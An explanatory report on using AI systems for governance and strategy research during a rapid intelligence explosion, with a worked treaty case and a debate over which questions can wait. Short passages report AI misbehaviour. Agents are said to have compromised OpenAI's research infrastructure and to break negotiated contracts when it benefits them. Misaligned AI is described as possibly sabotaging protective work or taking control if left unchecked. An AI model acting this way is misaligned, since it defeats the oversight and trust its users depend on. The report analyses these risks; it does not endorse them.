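# Using AI to do governance and strategy research during a rapid intelligence explosion

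## What is being proposed, and why would it matter?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Some researchers think one could begin within a few years, and several of them have proposed using the same AI systems to do much of the thinking that governments, companies and charities would need to cope with it. The systems would draft policy, analyse treaties, work out which decisions matter most and advise the people making those decisions.

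Suppose a government learns that AI systems at one company now do most of its research, and that the company's models are improving several times faster than a year ago. Three other governments propose an agreement to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a new model, and they want an answer in five weeks. The foreign ministry has six people who understand the subject. They need to know how a signatory could cheat, whether inspectors would notice, what the limit would cost domestic firms, what the other parties would trade away, and whether a very different agreement would serve the country better. Each question could take a small research team a year. Under the proposal this report examines, the six analysts would give all the questions to several thousand AI systems working as researchers, and spend the five weeks questioning the results and choosing among them.

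Most of that work is governance research, which covers what laws, institutions, standards and agreements should govern a technology and how they would operate. Here, that includes who inspects the data centres and what happens when a party withdraws. Strategy research covers what is likely to happen, which decisions matter most and what an actor should do first. For the ministry, that includes whether to spend its five weeks on the agreement at all, or whether protecting domestic AI models from theft is more urgent. Some authors call strategy research macrostrategy when it concerns civilisation as a whole.

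Technical safety research differs from governance research because its questions can typically be tested by experiment. For example, researchers can run a model to see whether it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and whether a change in training removes those goals. Nobody can repeat a treaty under the same conditions to compare outcomes. The fields overlap, since verifying an agreement takes chip engineers as well as lawyers, but an AI system that is excellent at training experiments may still be a mediocre adviser on whether to sign the agreement.

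The thousands of AI researchers in the example supply AI labour, which is cognitive work done by AI systems. One can measure it by the human work it replaces or by the computing it uses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the first measure, counting the remote human researchers who would contribute as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a great deal of AI labour mainly because of two trends. They estimated that the computing available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow about 25 times as many copies each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI effort ever matched human effort and the trends held, total effort would rise thirteenfold in the following year, from 2 units to about 26, while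 human effort alone would have grown from 1 unit to 1.04.

That calculation covers only the quantity of work, not its quality. It also assumes that the trends continue until parity. Research effort does not turn into technology at a fixed rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expected slower gains wherever progress depends on expensive or lengthy experiments.

### How the proposal took shape

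Lukas Finnveden's *Project Ideas* (2024), which appears on the site of the research organisation Forethought, was an early list of the problems. He noted that if world output doubled in a single year, growth would be roughly 30 times faster than now, and that if technology sped up by the same factor, a century of discoveries would arrive in a few years. He thought existing methods of governance could barely keep up with the present rate of change. He proposed questions to study beforehand, such as how rival states could monitor each other well enough to slow down together, and what would happen to one person, one vote if voters could be copied like computer files. He also sketched some answers, including a norm against any country starting an intelligence explosion on its own, a cap on growth at five times the 2023 rate, and a constitutional convention of a thousand people. Nearly all of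 this was work for humans, but Finnveden also predicted strong incentives to hand parts of politics, such as drafting proposals and negotiating, to more effective AI systems.

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse widened the list and made the case for urgency, partly through a thought experiment in which a century of change happens in a decade. They argued that some problems would arrive before anyone had made a superintelligent AI safe, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before then. They therefore rejected the view, common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that a safe system would solve everything else. Their recommended preparations included building and testing AI tools for forecasting, deal-making and advising decision-makers before the explosion was under way.

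Three days later Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt published *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), also with Forethought. ("Existential" refers to risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.) They added that people can partly choose when such tools arrive, by collecting examples of good work to train on, writing tests that reward the right skill, or persuading whoever controls the computing power to use some of it for negotiation software. During rapid progress, getting a tool even a few months earlier could mean that a remedy arrives before the danger it addresses. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted around 30% of the people working on existential risk to start focusing on such tools immediately.

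Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out a plan for "crunch time" in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025. Crunch time is her name for the possibly short interval between AI automating AI research and AI becoming too powerful to control. She said it might last about 12 months without intervention, and that companies would by default put almost all their AI labour into making better AI. She wants as much of that labour as possible redirected to protective work, which covers making later AI systems safe, defending against pandemics and cyberattacks, and helping people negotiate and make decisions. By then, funders who now mostly pay human salaries might mostly pay for computing.

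She acknowledged that the plan works only if the interval exists, people notice that they are in it, and it lasts at least six months or a year. If AI went from useful to overwhelming in days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The plan could also fail if abilities arrived in an unlucky order, with systems very good at improving AI but poor at everything else right up to the end.

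Cotra acknowledged that to many people worried about AI, this sounds like asking the source of the problem to solve it. She replied that earlier technologies had also helped people counter the threats they created. Criminals used cars to escape, but the police used them to give chase, and computers made hacking possible but also allowed automatic scanning for intrusions. These precedents only partly support her case, because the police had decades to buy cars, and she conceded that the window here is unusually short. When Wiblin asked why one would not simply pause, she said she hoped for a slowdown and would gladly stretch the one-year transition to ten years or more. People would still have to decide what to do during a pause, and she thinks using AI labour for protection is a large part of the answer.

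### How far AI has automated AI research

Crunch time begins with the automation of AI research, so measurements of that automation are the nearest thing to a clock. OpenAI published two sets in the autumn of 2026. In September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. (An agent here is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using a computer as it goes.)

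The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models to users. Because the rates differed this much between two technical jobs at the same company, anyone should be cautious about using agents' programming ability to predict their ability at policy analysis.

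In the September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share, although use had grown in every category. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Researchers may have delegated less than the agents could do, but the best-documented case of AI automating research still offers little evidence about the part that most resembles strategy.

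An outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks at the AI developer Anthropic between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that merges many benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When models from all developers were included, the multiple was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how unsure it was. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgement.

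A doubling is far short of the ministry's emergency, but the speed-up may grow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Later in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. That is a problem for any plan that depends on noticing when crunch time has begun.

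How much acceleration is coming remains in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular forecasts of the length of task an AI system can finish 80% of the time with internal data released by OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion, overshot both by more than a hundredfold. This is a good reason to distrust dates derived from benchmark charts, but it is weaker evidence against acceleration itself, since OpenAI's own success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

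People disagree even more about the economy. Wiblin said informed people's forecasts for AI's peak effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to growth of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra traced the gap to two starting points. One camp looks at the past 150 years, when growth in the leading economies stayed near 2% a year despite the arrival of electricity, television and computers. The other looks at the past 10,000 years, over which growth sped up many times, and expects it to do so again once AI systems and robots can make more of themselves. The proposal requires only that change be too fast for six analysts to keep up with, and a sustained several-fold acceleration might be enough for that. If the first camp is right, AI labour would still be useful to a ministry, which would have years to learn to use it.

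### What the proposal depends on

Even if events move as fast as Cotra fears, the plan works only if the AI systems are capable enough, their output is trustworthy, and people are able to act on it.

It is uncertain how capable AI will be at this research, because AI systems improve fastest on tasks where success can be checked quickly. Code can be tested right away, but it may take ten years to learn whether a treaty clause works. Cotra expected AI to perform increasingly worse on work less like software and machine-learning research, and named policy design and negotiation among the tasks at which it might not be good enough in time. She thought that systems that excel at AI research could partly fix this during crunch time by spending some of their effort on giving AI the missing skills.

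An AI's work is hard to trust even when it has nothing to do with AI safety. Wiblin suggested that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, would be most dangerous when asked to help with alignment, the job of fixing such goals. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a system seeking power would have as much reason to sabotage a pandemic defence or keep its users from thinking clearly. Users could not check everything it produced without slowing the work to human speed, but if they checked nothing, they might hand it control. A recent incident gives this concern some support. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

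The last requirement mostly concerns the ministry. In five weeks, thousands of AI researchers can produce far more than six people can read, and the minister, the cabinet and the legislature still have to understand the choice and agree on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to limit good decisions, even with superintelligent advisers.

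## What work would the AI systems do?

The ministry's six analysts would have to split the question "should we sign?" into jobs before giving it to thousands of AI researchers. Each job would take in source material and produce something the analysts can use. These eight jobs cover most governance and strategy research.

| Job | What the AI systems receive | What they produce | What a person still does |
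|---|---|---|---|
| Watching developments | News, company filings, satellite images, the ministry's own records | A short list of changes that matter, with likely motives | Decides what is worth watching |
| Forecasting | A question in ordinary language | Precise versions of the question, each with a probability | Picks the version that matches what they meant |
| Building scenarios | A situation and a proposed action | Hundreds of simulated futures and the points where they diverge | Judges which are credible, adds what the simulation missed |
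| Comparing policy options | Options, goals and evidence | The likely effect of each option under several views of the world | Decides how much each goal counts |
| Drafting rules | An agreed policy and the existing law | Legal text with definitions and notes | Confirms that the text does what was agreed |
| Analysing treaties | Treaty texts and records of how states applied them | Comparisons of clauses, precedents, loopholes | Decides which precedents apply |
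| Preparing negotiations | One side's priorities and what it knows of the others' | Offers the others might accept, fallback positions | Sets the limits, meets the other side, makes the commitments |
| Briefing a decision-maker | The results of the other jobs | Two pages | Asks questions, decides, answers for the decision |

In their Forethought paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call tools for the first few jobs epistemic applications, which help people see problems coming and work out what to do. They count AI for philosophy among these, because a subtle moral error could also be catastrophic. Coordination applications help groups reach agreements and keep them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt go beyond the ministry's list here by suggesting AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak secrets. They also warn that coordination tools could help a small clique take power, and that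 tools for making binding commitments could start a race to issue credible threats.

### How the tools would work

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes in fair detail three tools that Forethought hopes others will build. If an analyst asked how good British AI will be in two years, the forecasting tool would turn this into several questions with definite answers, look up how often similar things have happened, gather current information and give a probability for each question. It would also explain how these questions differ from what the analyst probably had in mind. Events eventually settle most forecasts, so developers can score the tool and train it on its record.

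The scenario tool would start from a situation and a proposed action, and identify the main actors. AI systems would then play those actors, while another system, the "game master", decides what each move leads to. After hundreds of runs, the tool would report which outcomes were common and where small changes altered the result. The game master is the weak point because any consistent error it makes, such as underrating how governments react to humiliation, would affect every run. Agreement among hundreds of runs would therefore not show that the result is right. Developers can test the method on historical cases, but nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. *TradeWar* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents negotiate over trade, comes with a statement that it is not meant to predict anything or guide real policy.

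Some of this work may be better left to people. A foresight practitioner, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, argued that much of the value of scenario planning comes from putting the relevant people in a room and making them think about the future. If officials only receive finished options, they may lose their skill at scenario planning, and nobody with local knowledge will notice when an option is missing.

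The third sketch describes a tool for watching developments, built on a database of facts about people and organisations. When a news story arrives, the tool compares it with the database and suggests what the actors might want. Forethought concedes that plausible theories are easy to generate, and that the important information is often secret in the situations where such analysis would help most.

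There are more working examples of AI systems doing the legal jobs. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) covers systems in which one AI drafts a document, another validates it and a third checks compliance. It also covers a system that evaluates and drafts bilateral agreements. However, fluent writing can make a draft's legal weaknesses harder to notice. The small models tested in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) did well on formal drafting quality but worse on compliance and the allocation of risk.

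In a podcast, Vaintrob described how each party to a negotiation might give an AI delegate its preferences and tell it what it may reveal. The delegates would go through many proposals and return with one for the humans to accept or reject. A trusted system could also examine a state's data centre, confirm that nothing forbidden was happening there, and then provably forget everything else it had seen. Current agents fall short of this. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that they negotiated worse deals than a simple rule for making concessions, and broke contracts when doing so benefited them.

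The last job is to prepare the relevant facts for whatever decision someone is facing, much as a good private secretary does. Forethought calls the tool for this an automated deep briefing.

*Announcing Deep Thought* (MacAskill and Dalton, 2026), posted on 1 April, appears to be an April Fools' joke. It introduces "the world's first fully automated macrostrategy researcher", with a perfect score on its benchmark.

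### What becomes affordable when thinking is cheap

Ministries already do most of the eight jobs, and AI systems would do them faster. A few of the methods would be new, because they take more hours of work than any ministry's staff could ever have supplied.

One task is searching the space of possible agreements. Vaintrob points out that human negotiators revise a proposal only a few times, since each round takes so much research and discussion, and that they sometimes limit the number of parties to keep the process manageable. If an agreement has ten open clauses with four possible wordings each, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible versions. Six states can form 63 coalitions (counting each state alone), so testing every version against every coalition's interests takes about 66 million judgements. At five minutes each, these would take one analyst roughly 2,750 years. If an AI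 judgement cost one cent, the whole search would cost about $660,000.

The search is only as good as the AI's model of what each coalition wants, and errors in that model become more dangerous as the search gets larger. Among a million agreements, the highest-scoring one is likely to be one the model overrates. The analysts would do better to find what the top few hundred have in common and check those features with people who know the governments concerned.

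Another method is to update all existing research when one fact changes. Suppose the ministry has 400 memos on AI, and researchers discover how to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Some memos rely on the old figure directly, and others rely on conclusions drawn from it. Today someone would correct the two or three memos they remembered and leave the rest slightly wrong. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in their Forethought paper, suggest that AI could update the whole collection with each new piece of information and mark where it calls for a serious change of strategy. An analyst would then read perhaps a dozen marked passages instead of 400 memos.

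More computing will help some tasks more than others. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), notes that some recent models keep improving when they use far more computing on a task than they typically did in training. He expects this to go furthest where small improvements are easy to recognise, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. Searching for loopholes partly fits that description, since each one found is visible progress, but deciding what a country should want fits it much less.

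### AMTAIR, a built example

Policies are hard to compare when experts explain their reasoning in long essays that start from different assumptions. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk by hand, from reading and interviews with experts. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, built AMTAIR, a prototype that uses language models to do similar mapping from written arguments. It produces a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect which, with a table of probabilities for each event.

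The thesis's design chapter, *AMTAIR*, splits the extraction into two stages. In the first, a language model reads the text and lists the claims and the links between them, without numbers. A person can correct this outline before the software generates a question for every probability the network needs. In the second stage, the model answers these questions, using the author's own figures where there are any and otherwise interpreting words such as "likely". The number of questions grows quickly, because an event that depends on three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their eight combinations. Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe needed more than 100 probabilities.

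Meyer also had two people extract a network from another paper by hand. They agreed closely about what caused what, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each took four to six hours, while the software took less than two minutes. The software's accuracy has yet to be properly tested, and much of the chapter's "results" section describes what Meyer expected to find.

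The worked examples give some reason for caution. In a toy text about a garden, the statement that people "usually" don't run the sprinkler when it rains became a 1% chance that they do, which is a strong reading of "usually". In the Carlsmith network, humanity has a 20.8% chance of losing control, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives almost 20%, but the network lists the overall probability of catastrophe as 5%. A few lines of code could catch this kind of contradiction, which is an advantage of turning prose into numbers.

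Meyer then used the network for an illustrative policy comparison, in which mandatory safety certification cuts the chance that a developer deploys a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. But the first drop, a relative reduction of roughly 70–85%, is an assumption borrowed from regulation in other fields, and the second is about the same size, so the result mostly reflects that assumption. The network would be more useful for showing which assumptions matter, for example by running the same policy through the networks of experts who disagree. Meyer admits in *From Prototype to Platform* that the current version is prone to puzzling failures on unexpected input.

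### A worked case: limiting training runs

Suppose two states are negotiating an agreement to limit training runs, and the analysts work for the one that is ahead by about seven months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes the same gap between the United States and China. Many of the terms in this invented case come from published proposals.

The AI systems begin by listing what each side wants, citing the speeches, budgets and past votes behind each entry. Both states want to prevent anyone from building an AI that nobody can control. The leading state also wants to keep its lead and hide its companies' secrets from inspectors. The trailing state wants to avoid an agreement that keeps it in second place, and to keep its chips running for hospitals and factories. An analyst can check in minutes that a minister gave a particular speech, but has to judge whether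 the minister meant it and how each state ranks its aims. Finke ranks what signatories would want from the rules for relaxing a limit, with an accurate measure of the remaining danger first and national sovereignty second, but this ranking depends on how seriously the signatories take the danger.

**Candidate terms.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, already contains a complete draft agreement. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent,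 together outside a monitored site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found that they focus mostly on policing known sites and less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Exit rules are even less developed. Finke examined eight existing treaties or treaty regimes and found none that specified when the whole agreement should end. The AI systems have 720 packages to compare, given five possible ceilings, four limits on unmonitored chips, four kinds of inspection, three exit rules and three notice periods. The analysts can check that each term matches its source, but they have to judge for themselves whether the list leaves out a better idea.

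A state's incentive to cheat depends on what it gains from a secret training run (*g*), what it loses if the other side catches it (*c*), and the chance of being caught in time (*p*). Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pc*, or when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *c*). If the gain equals the penalty, inspectors must catch more than half of all attempts to deter cheating. If the gain is four times the penalty, they must catch more than 80%. Finke assumes that neither side can switch off the other's chips, so the main penalty is a damaged reputation, which could be small next to the gain from overtaking a rival.

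The chance of being caught depends on how large a secret site has to be. An H100 performs perhaps 5 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so reaching the limit of 10^24 operations takes about 23,000 chip-days. A thousand hidden chips would break the limit in a little over three weeks, while 16 would need about four years, which helps explain why the draft sets its limit on unmonitored chips so low. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site once it has around 10,000 H100s. Cheats would therefore aim for a site between 16 and 10,000 chips, and they could draw on the hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips that have no known owner. Inspectors would have to establish that each side's declarations are complete as well as correct, a standard that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes from nuclear inspections.

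Anyone can redo the arithmetic, and the two states could test detection by hiding a practice site and timing how long it takes to find. The values of *g* and *c* are guesses. The model also unrealistically treats each state as a single calculating person.

The AI systems now draft the articles of the agreement from the chosen package. The central one might read, "Neither party shall conduct a training run exceeding 10^24 operations." Software can check that defined terms keep the same meaning throughout and that cross-references are correct. Lawyers from both sides still have to agree that the text matches the bargain.

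**Loopholes.** Other AI systems, with no stake in the draft, look for ways to obey it while defeating its purpose. That sentence has several:

- It binds the states and says nothing about private companies.
- A developer could train up to the limit, stop, and start a "new" run from the resulting model.
- A developer could put the extra computing into later training, or into letting a finished model think for longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects substantial danger to come from these stages.
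- A developer could simply wait, since better algorithms will bring dangerous abilities below the ceiling.

Better wording fixes the first two. Each party could promise to prevent such runs by anyone under its jurisdiction, and the count could include all the training behind any earlier model that a developer builds on. The third needs further limits, at least on how people use finished models. The fourth needs a procedure for lowering the ceiling or restrictions on the research itself, because no definition can fix it. Scher and colleagues propose research restrictions, verified partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

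A lawyer can check a reported loophole by following the text step by step, though false alarms still take time. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a language model flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, but many were vague phrases such as "reasonable timeframe", which legislators may have chosen on purpose. Showing that no loopholes remain is much harder. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but the full consequences emerged only in 2017, when the rule forced out the deputy prime minister and disrupted government for about 18 months.

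*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes a way to estimate how many flaws a search misses. Lawyers spent three to ten hours on each puzzle, planting a serious flaw in a real piece of legislation for AI models to find. The best model in mid-2025 succeeded 10% of the time, but that result is too old to be a good guide to current systems. The ministry could plant flaws in its own draft treaty in the same way. If the AI systems find only six of ten, they have probably missed some natural flaws too, particularly if those are harder to spot.

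The minister would get a **two-page brief**. It might recommend accepting the 10^24 ceiling only with the 16-chip limit and short-notice inspections, and asking for four months' notice before either side withdraws. Finke proposes that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The brief would also set out the strongest alternative and warn that the recommendation fails if hidden sites of around a thousand chips are already common.

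The analysts can trace every figure back to its source and confirm that the summary matches the longer work, but they cannot check line by line whether the brief includes the right material. A two-page brief leaves out nearly all of the 720 packages, and even an accurate one can push a minister towards the wrong package by omitting the facts that favour another. Someone who knows the minister's priorities has to read enough of the underlying work to notice such omissions. The treaty then still needs signatures and ratification, and AI labour may do little to speed those up.

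## Which questions can wait for AI researchers?

The six analysts in the ministry example have thousands of AI researchers to help them. A government preparing today has only human analysts, and many more questions than they could study. They could start with whatever seems most important, and they could leave some questions for later researchers, human or AI, who will be better equipped to answer them. People in the field often call this "punting".

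### The just-in-time argument

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the search for new drugs to show when deferring makes sense. If AI is about to speed up that search dramatically, someone who looks for promising molecules by hand today makes a real difference only until the AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed theirs.

Around the start of 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues made a similar case about strategy research, calling it the "just-in-time" perspective. They expect AI to eventually give the world far more capacity for such research. If capacity grew a hundredfold, a question that would now occupy the whole field for a year would take less than four days, provided researchers could divide up the work. Answering that question now gains very little unless somebody needs the answer before capacity grows. Cotton-Barratt and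 his colleagues therefore want researchers to start with the decisions people will face before then, even if some later questions matter more.

They call the time before then the early period. It ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. They roughly guessed that the period would last about five years, perhaps anywhere from 1.5 to 15.

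This definition depends on research capacity, so the early period could end before AI has changed much else, or long after it has. If AI becomes good at strategy late, because nobody can quickly tell good strategy from bad, much of the intelligence explosion could fall inside the early period. People would then have to rely mostly on their own thinking during that part of the explosion. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues generally assume some continuity, with small transformations arriving before the corresponding big ones.

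One proposal is to assume that questions about later-stage problems can wait unless someone gives a reason to study them now. The proposal applies this assumption to several subjects, including AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems can themselves benefit or be harmed.

| Subject | Could wait | Worth studying now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead on to later ones |
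| AI safety | How a government should deploy or align a superintelligence | Whether AI systems might seek power before they are superintelligent |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups, and coalitions that would oppose later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | A rough picture of what might happen soon after the early period |
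| Deals with AI systems | What goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal instead of committing sabotage | When AI systems capable of making deals will appear |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of self-report by AI systems | Which early decisions would be hard to reverse |

Most of the items in the last column concern timing, or an earlier, smaller version of the problem. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues also make an exception for foundational questions, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. If so, better concepts from humans would make all the later AI labour more useful. But such work is slow and hard to evaluate, so a team could spend the whole early period on it without knowing whether it had helped.

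They often recommend a low-effort first attempt even at a question that can wait, in case deferring it was a mistake. The attempt also helps people judge the AI's answer later, just as people find it easier to hire for a job they have done themselves.

### Where deferral fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some preparation can wait. For example, they expect advanced nanotechnology to come late and would have only a few people build expertise in it now. They also describe several conditions under which waiting is a mistake.

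**Some problems may arise before AI can help with them.** Someone might use AI of middling ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because whoever had seized control would also control the superintelligence. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to govern that disruption well. In some cases, people can delay the problem. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that people can think about space later, with much better advice.

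**A window closes.** States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. They count both space and the treatment of digital minds among the problems with a closing window for action, whereas Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues would postpone much of the work on each. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because decisions about dividing up the galaxies can wait beyond 2027, but diplomats may soon write rules about who can claim resources on the Moon, and those rules may be hard for their successors to change.

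**The remedy has a long lead time.** Lead time is the calendar time something needs before it is usable, however much labour is available. When it is long, the question must be answered well before the problem arises. Suppose secret training runs become dangerous in five years, and it takes four years to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and train inspectors. The ministry then has one year to decide what it wants. AI help that arrives in the third year is too late, even though it comes two years before the danger.

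AI labour could multiply strategy research so much because the work is almost entirely thinking. Training inspectors, building stockpiles and forming political coalitions also require people and factories. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by the time AI systems could help create the threat that protective equipment and vaccines guard against, they might not be much better than people at stockpiling them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of choosing leaders. Terms of office last for years, so voters and company boards may already be choosing the people who will be in charge during an intelligence explosion. Those leaders will also rely partly on what they learned beforehand.

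**Agreement is possible only before anyone knows who will win.** MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever builds it first. They argue that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to agree to share.

The opportunity for a deal shrinks as both states grow more confident that the leader would win. Suppose each state values a share *x* of all power at √*x*, so that the first tenth is worth much more to it than the last. A guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. If the winner would take everything and both states expect the leader to win with probability *p*, the leader will accept any guaranteed share above *p*², and its rival will accept any above (1 − *p*)². That leaves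 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p*(1 − *p*), of all power for them to bargain over. This is half at even odds, 18% when they give the leader a 90% chance of winning, and about 2% when they give it a 99% chance.

So the chance to make a deal fades gradually as it becomes clearer who will win the race. The example assumes that both states can bind themselves to the deal, which is doubtful when the winner would have a superintelligence to help break it. It also assumes that extra power matters less to a state the more it has. If a state's leaders value the last tenth of power as much as the first, there is nothing to bargain over, whatever the odds.

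### A discount or a filter

The just-in-time argument is strongest if AI help is certain to come in time. The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues that such help usually isn't certain. The intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that ignores the question, the work might need abilities that improve slowly, or people might need the answer earlier than they expected.

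Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI researchers will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, and a 50% chance that they will add almost nothing. Today's work keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it keeps about half. If the chance of the first case is 90%, today's work keeps about a tenth of its value on average.

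Even if the chance of later help from AI halves a topic's value, that often shouldn't change what someone works on. Ord points out that a person's best topic in one category can easily be more than twice as valuable as their best topic in another, because people's skills and opportunities differ so much. An expert on space law may still do more good with space law than by becoming a mediocre analyst of the AI industry. On this view, the chance of later help is one factor in choosing a topic, but isn't enough on its own to rule out late-stage topics.

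Ord then asks how a whole field should divide its effort. He assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of value, so an extra researcher is half as useful on a topic that already has twice as many. Suppose a topic has importance *I*, *E* researchers, and a chance *q* that later AI work will make today's work redundant. One more researcher then adds roughly *I*(1 − *q*)/*E*. The field does best when this added value is equal across topics, so *E* should be proportional to *I*(1 − *q*).

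Suppose a research fund has 16 researchers and three equally important topics. The first needs an answer before any AI help could come, the second has a 50% chance of overwhelming help from AI, and the third has a 90% chance. Ord's rule gives them ten researchers, five and one. More than a third of the researchers would then work on questions that AI has at least a 50% chance of answering for them, which is much more effort than a quick first attempt would take.

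Logarithmic returns are a reasonable starting assumption when you know nothing about a problem, but returns on some problems aren't logarithmic. When covid appeared, doubling vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to supply billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have mattered a great deal. If the third topic needs at least four researchers before it produces anything useful, the fund should give it four or none. Ord noted that he had allowed for only two outcomes, overwhelming help or hardly any, and wasn't sure how best to relax that assumption.

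Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but objected to treating the problem as a simple discount. Work on a deferrable question is useful mainly in futures where the AI help does not arrive, so he thought researchers may need to plan specifically for those futures. They look worse than the others, but he was unsure whether people today have more influence over them or less. He also pointed out that people might be able to make the help more likely, which could be more valuable than preparing for its absence.

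Under his suggestion, a paper on space governance written for a world without AI advice should give busy officials a plan they could use as it stands, rather than end with a list of problems for later study. Ord agreed that researchers can do a late-stage project this way, but found the idea harder to apply when choosing between projects.

They disagreed more about how confident anyone can be. Ord doubts that people can often be more than 90% confident of getting ample AI help on a key question. Cotton-Barratt thinks they can, because a technological singularity would bring enormous progress in many directions, and tools for strategy are an obvious thing to build. Similarly, he argues, people before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would become far better able to think about space before anyone reached the Moon.

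They would have been right, but the comparison makes his case look stronger than it is. More than a century of industrial growth came before the Moon landing, whereas an intelligence explosion might leave only months between the new capacity and the decisions that need it. The disagreement matters in practice because, under Ord's rule, a topic with a 99% chance of AI help deserves only a tenth of the effort of one with a 90% chance. Cotton-Barratt wants to commit a substantial part of the field's effort to his view, but not all of it, so he and Ord may disagree less about next year's hiring than about the probabilities.

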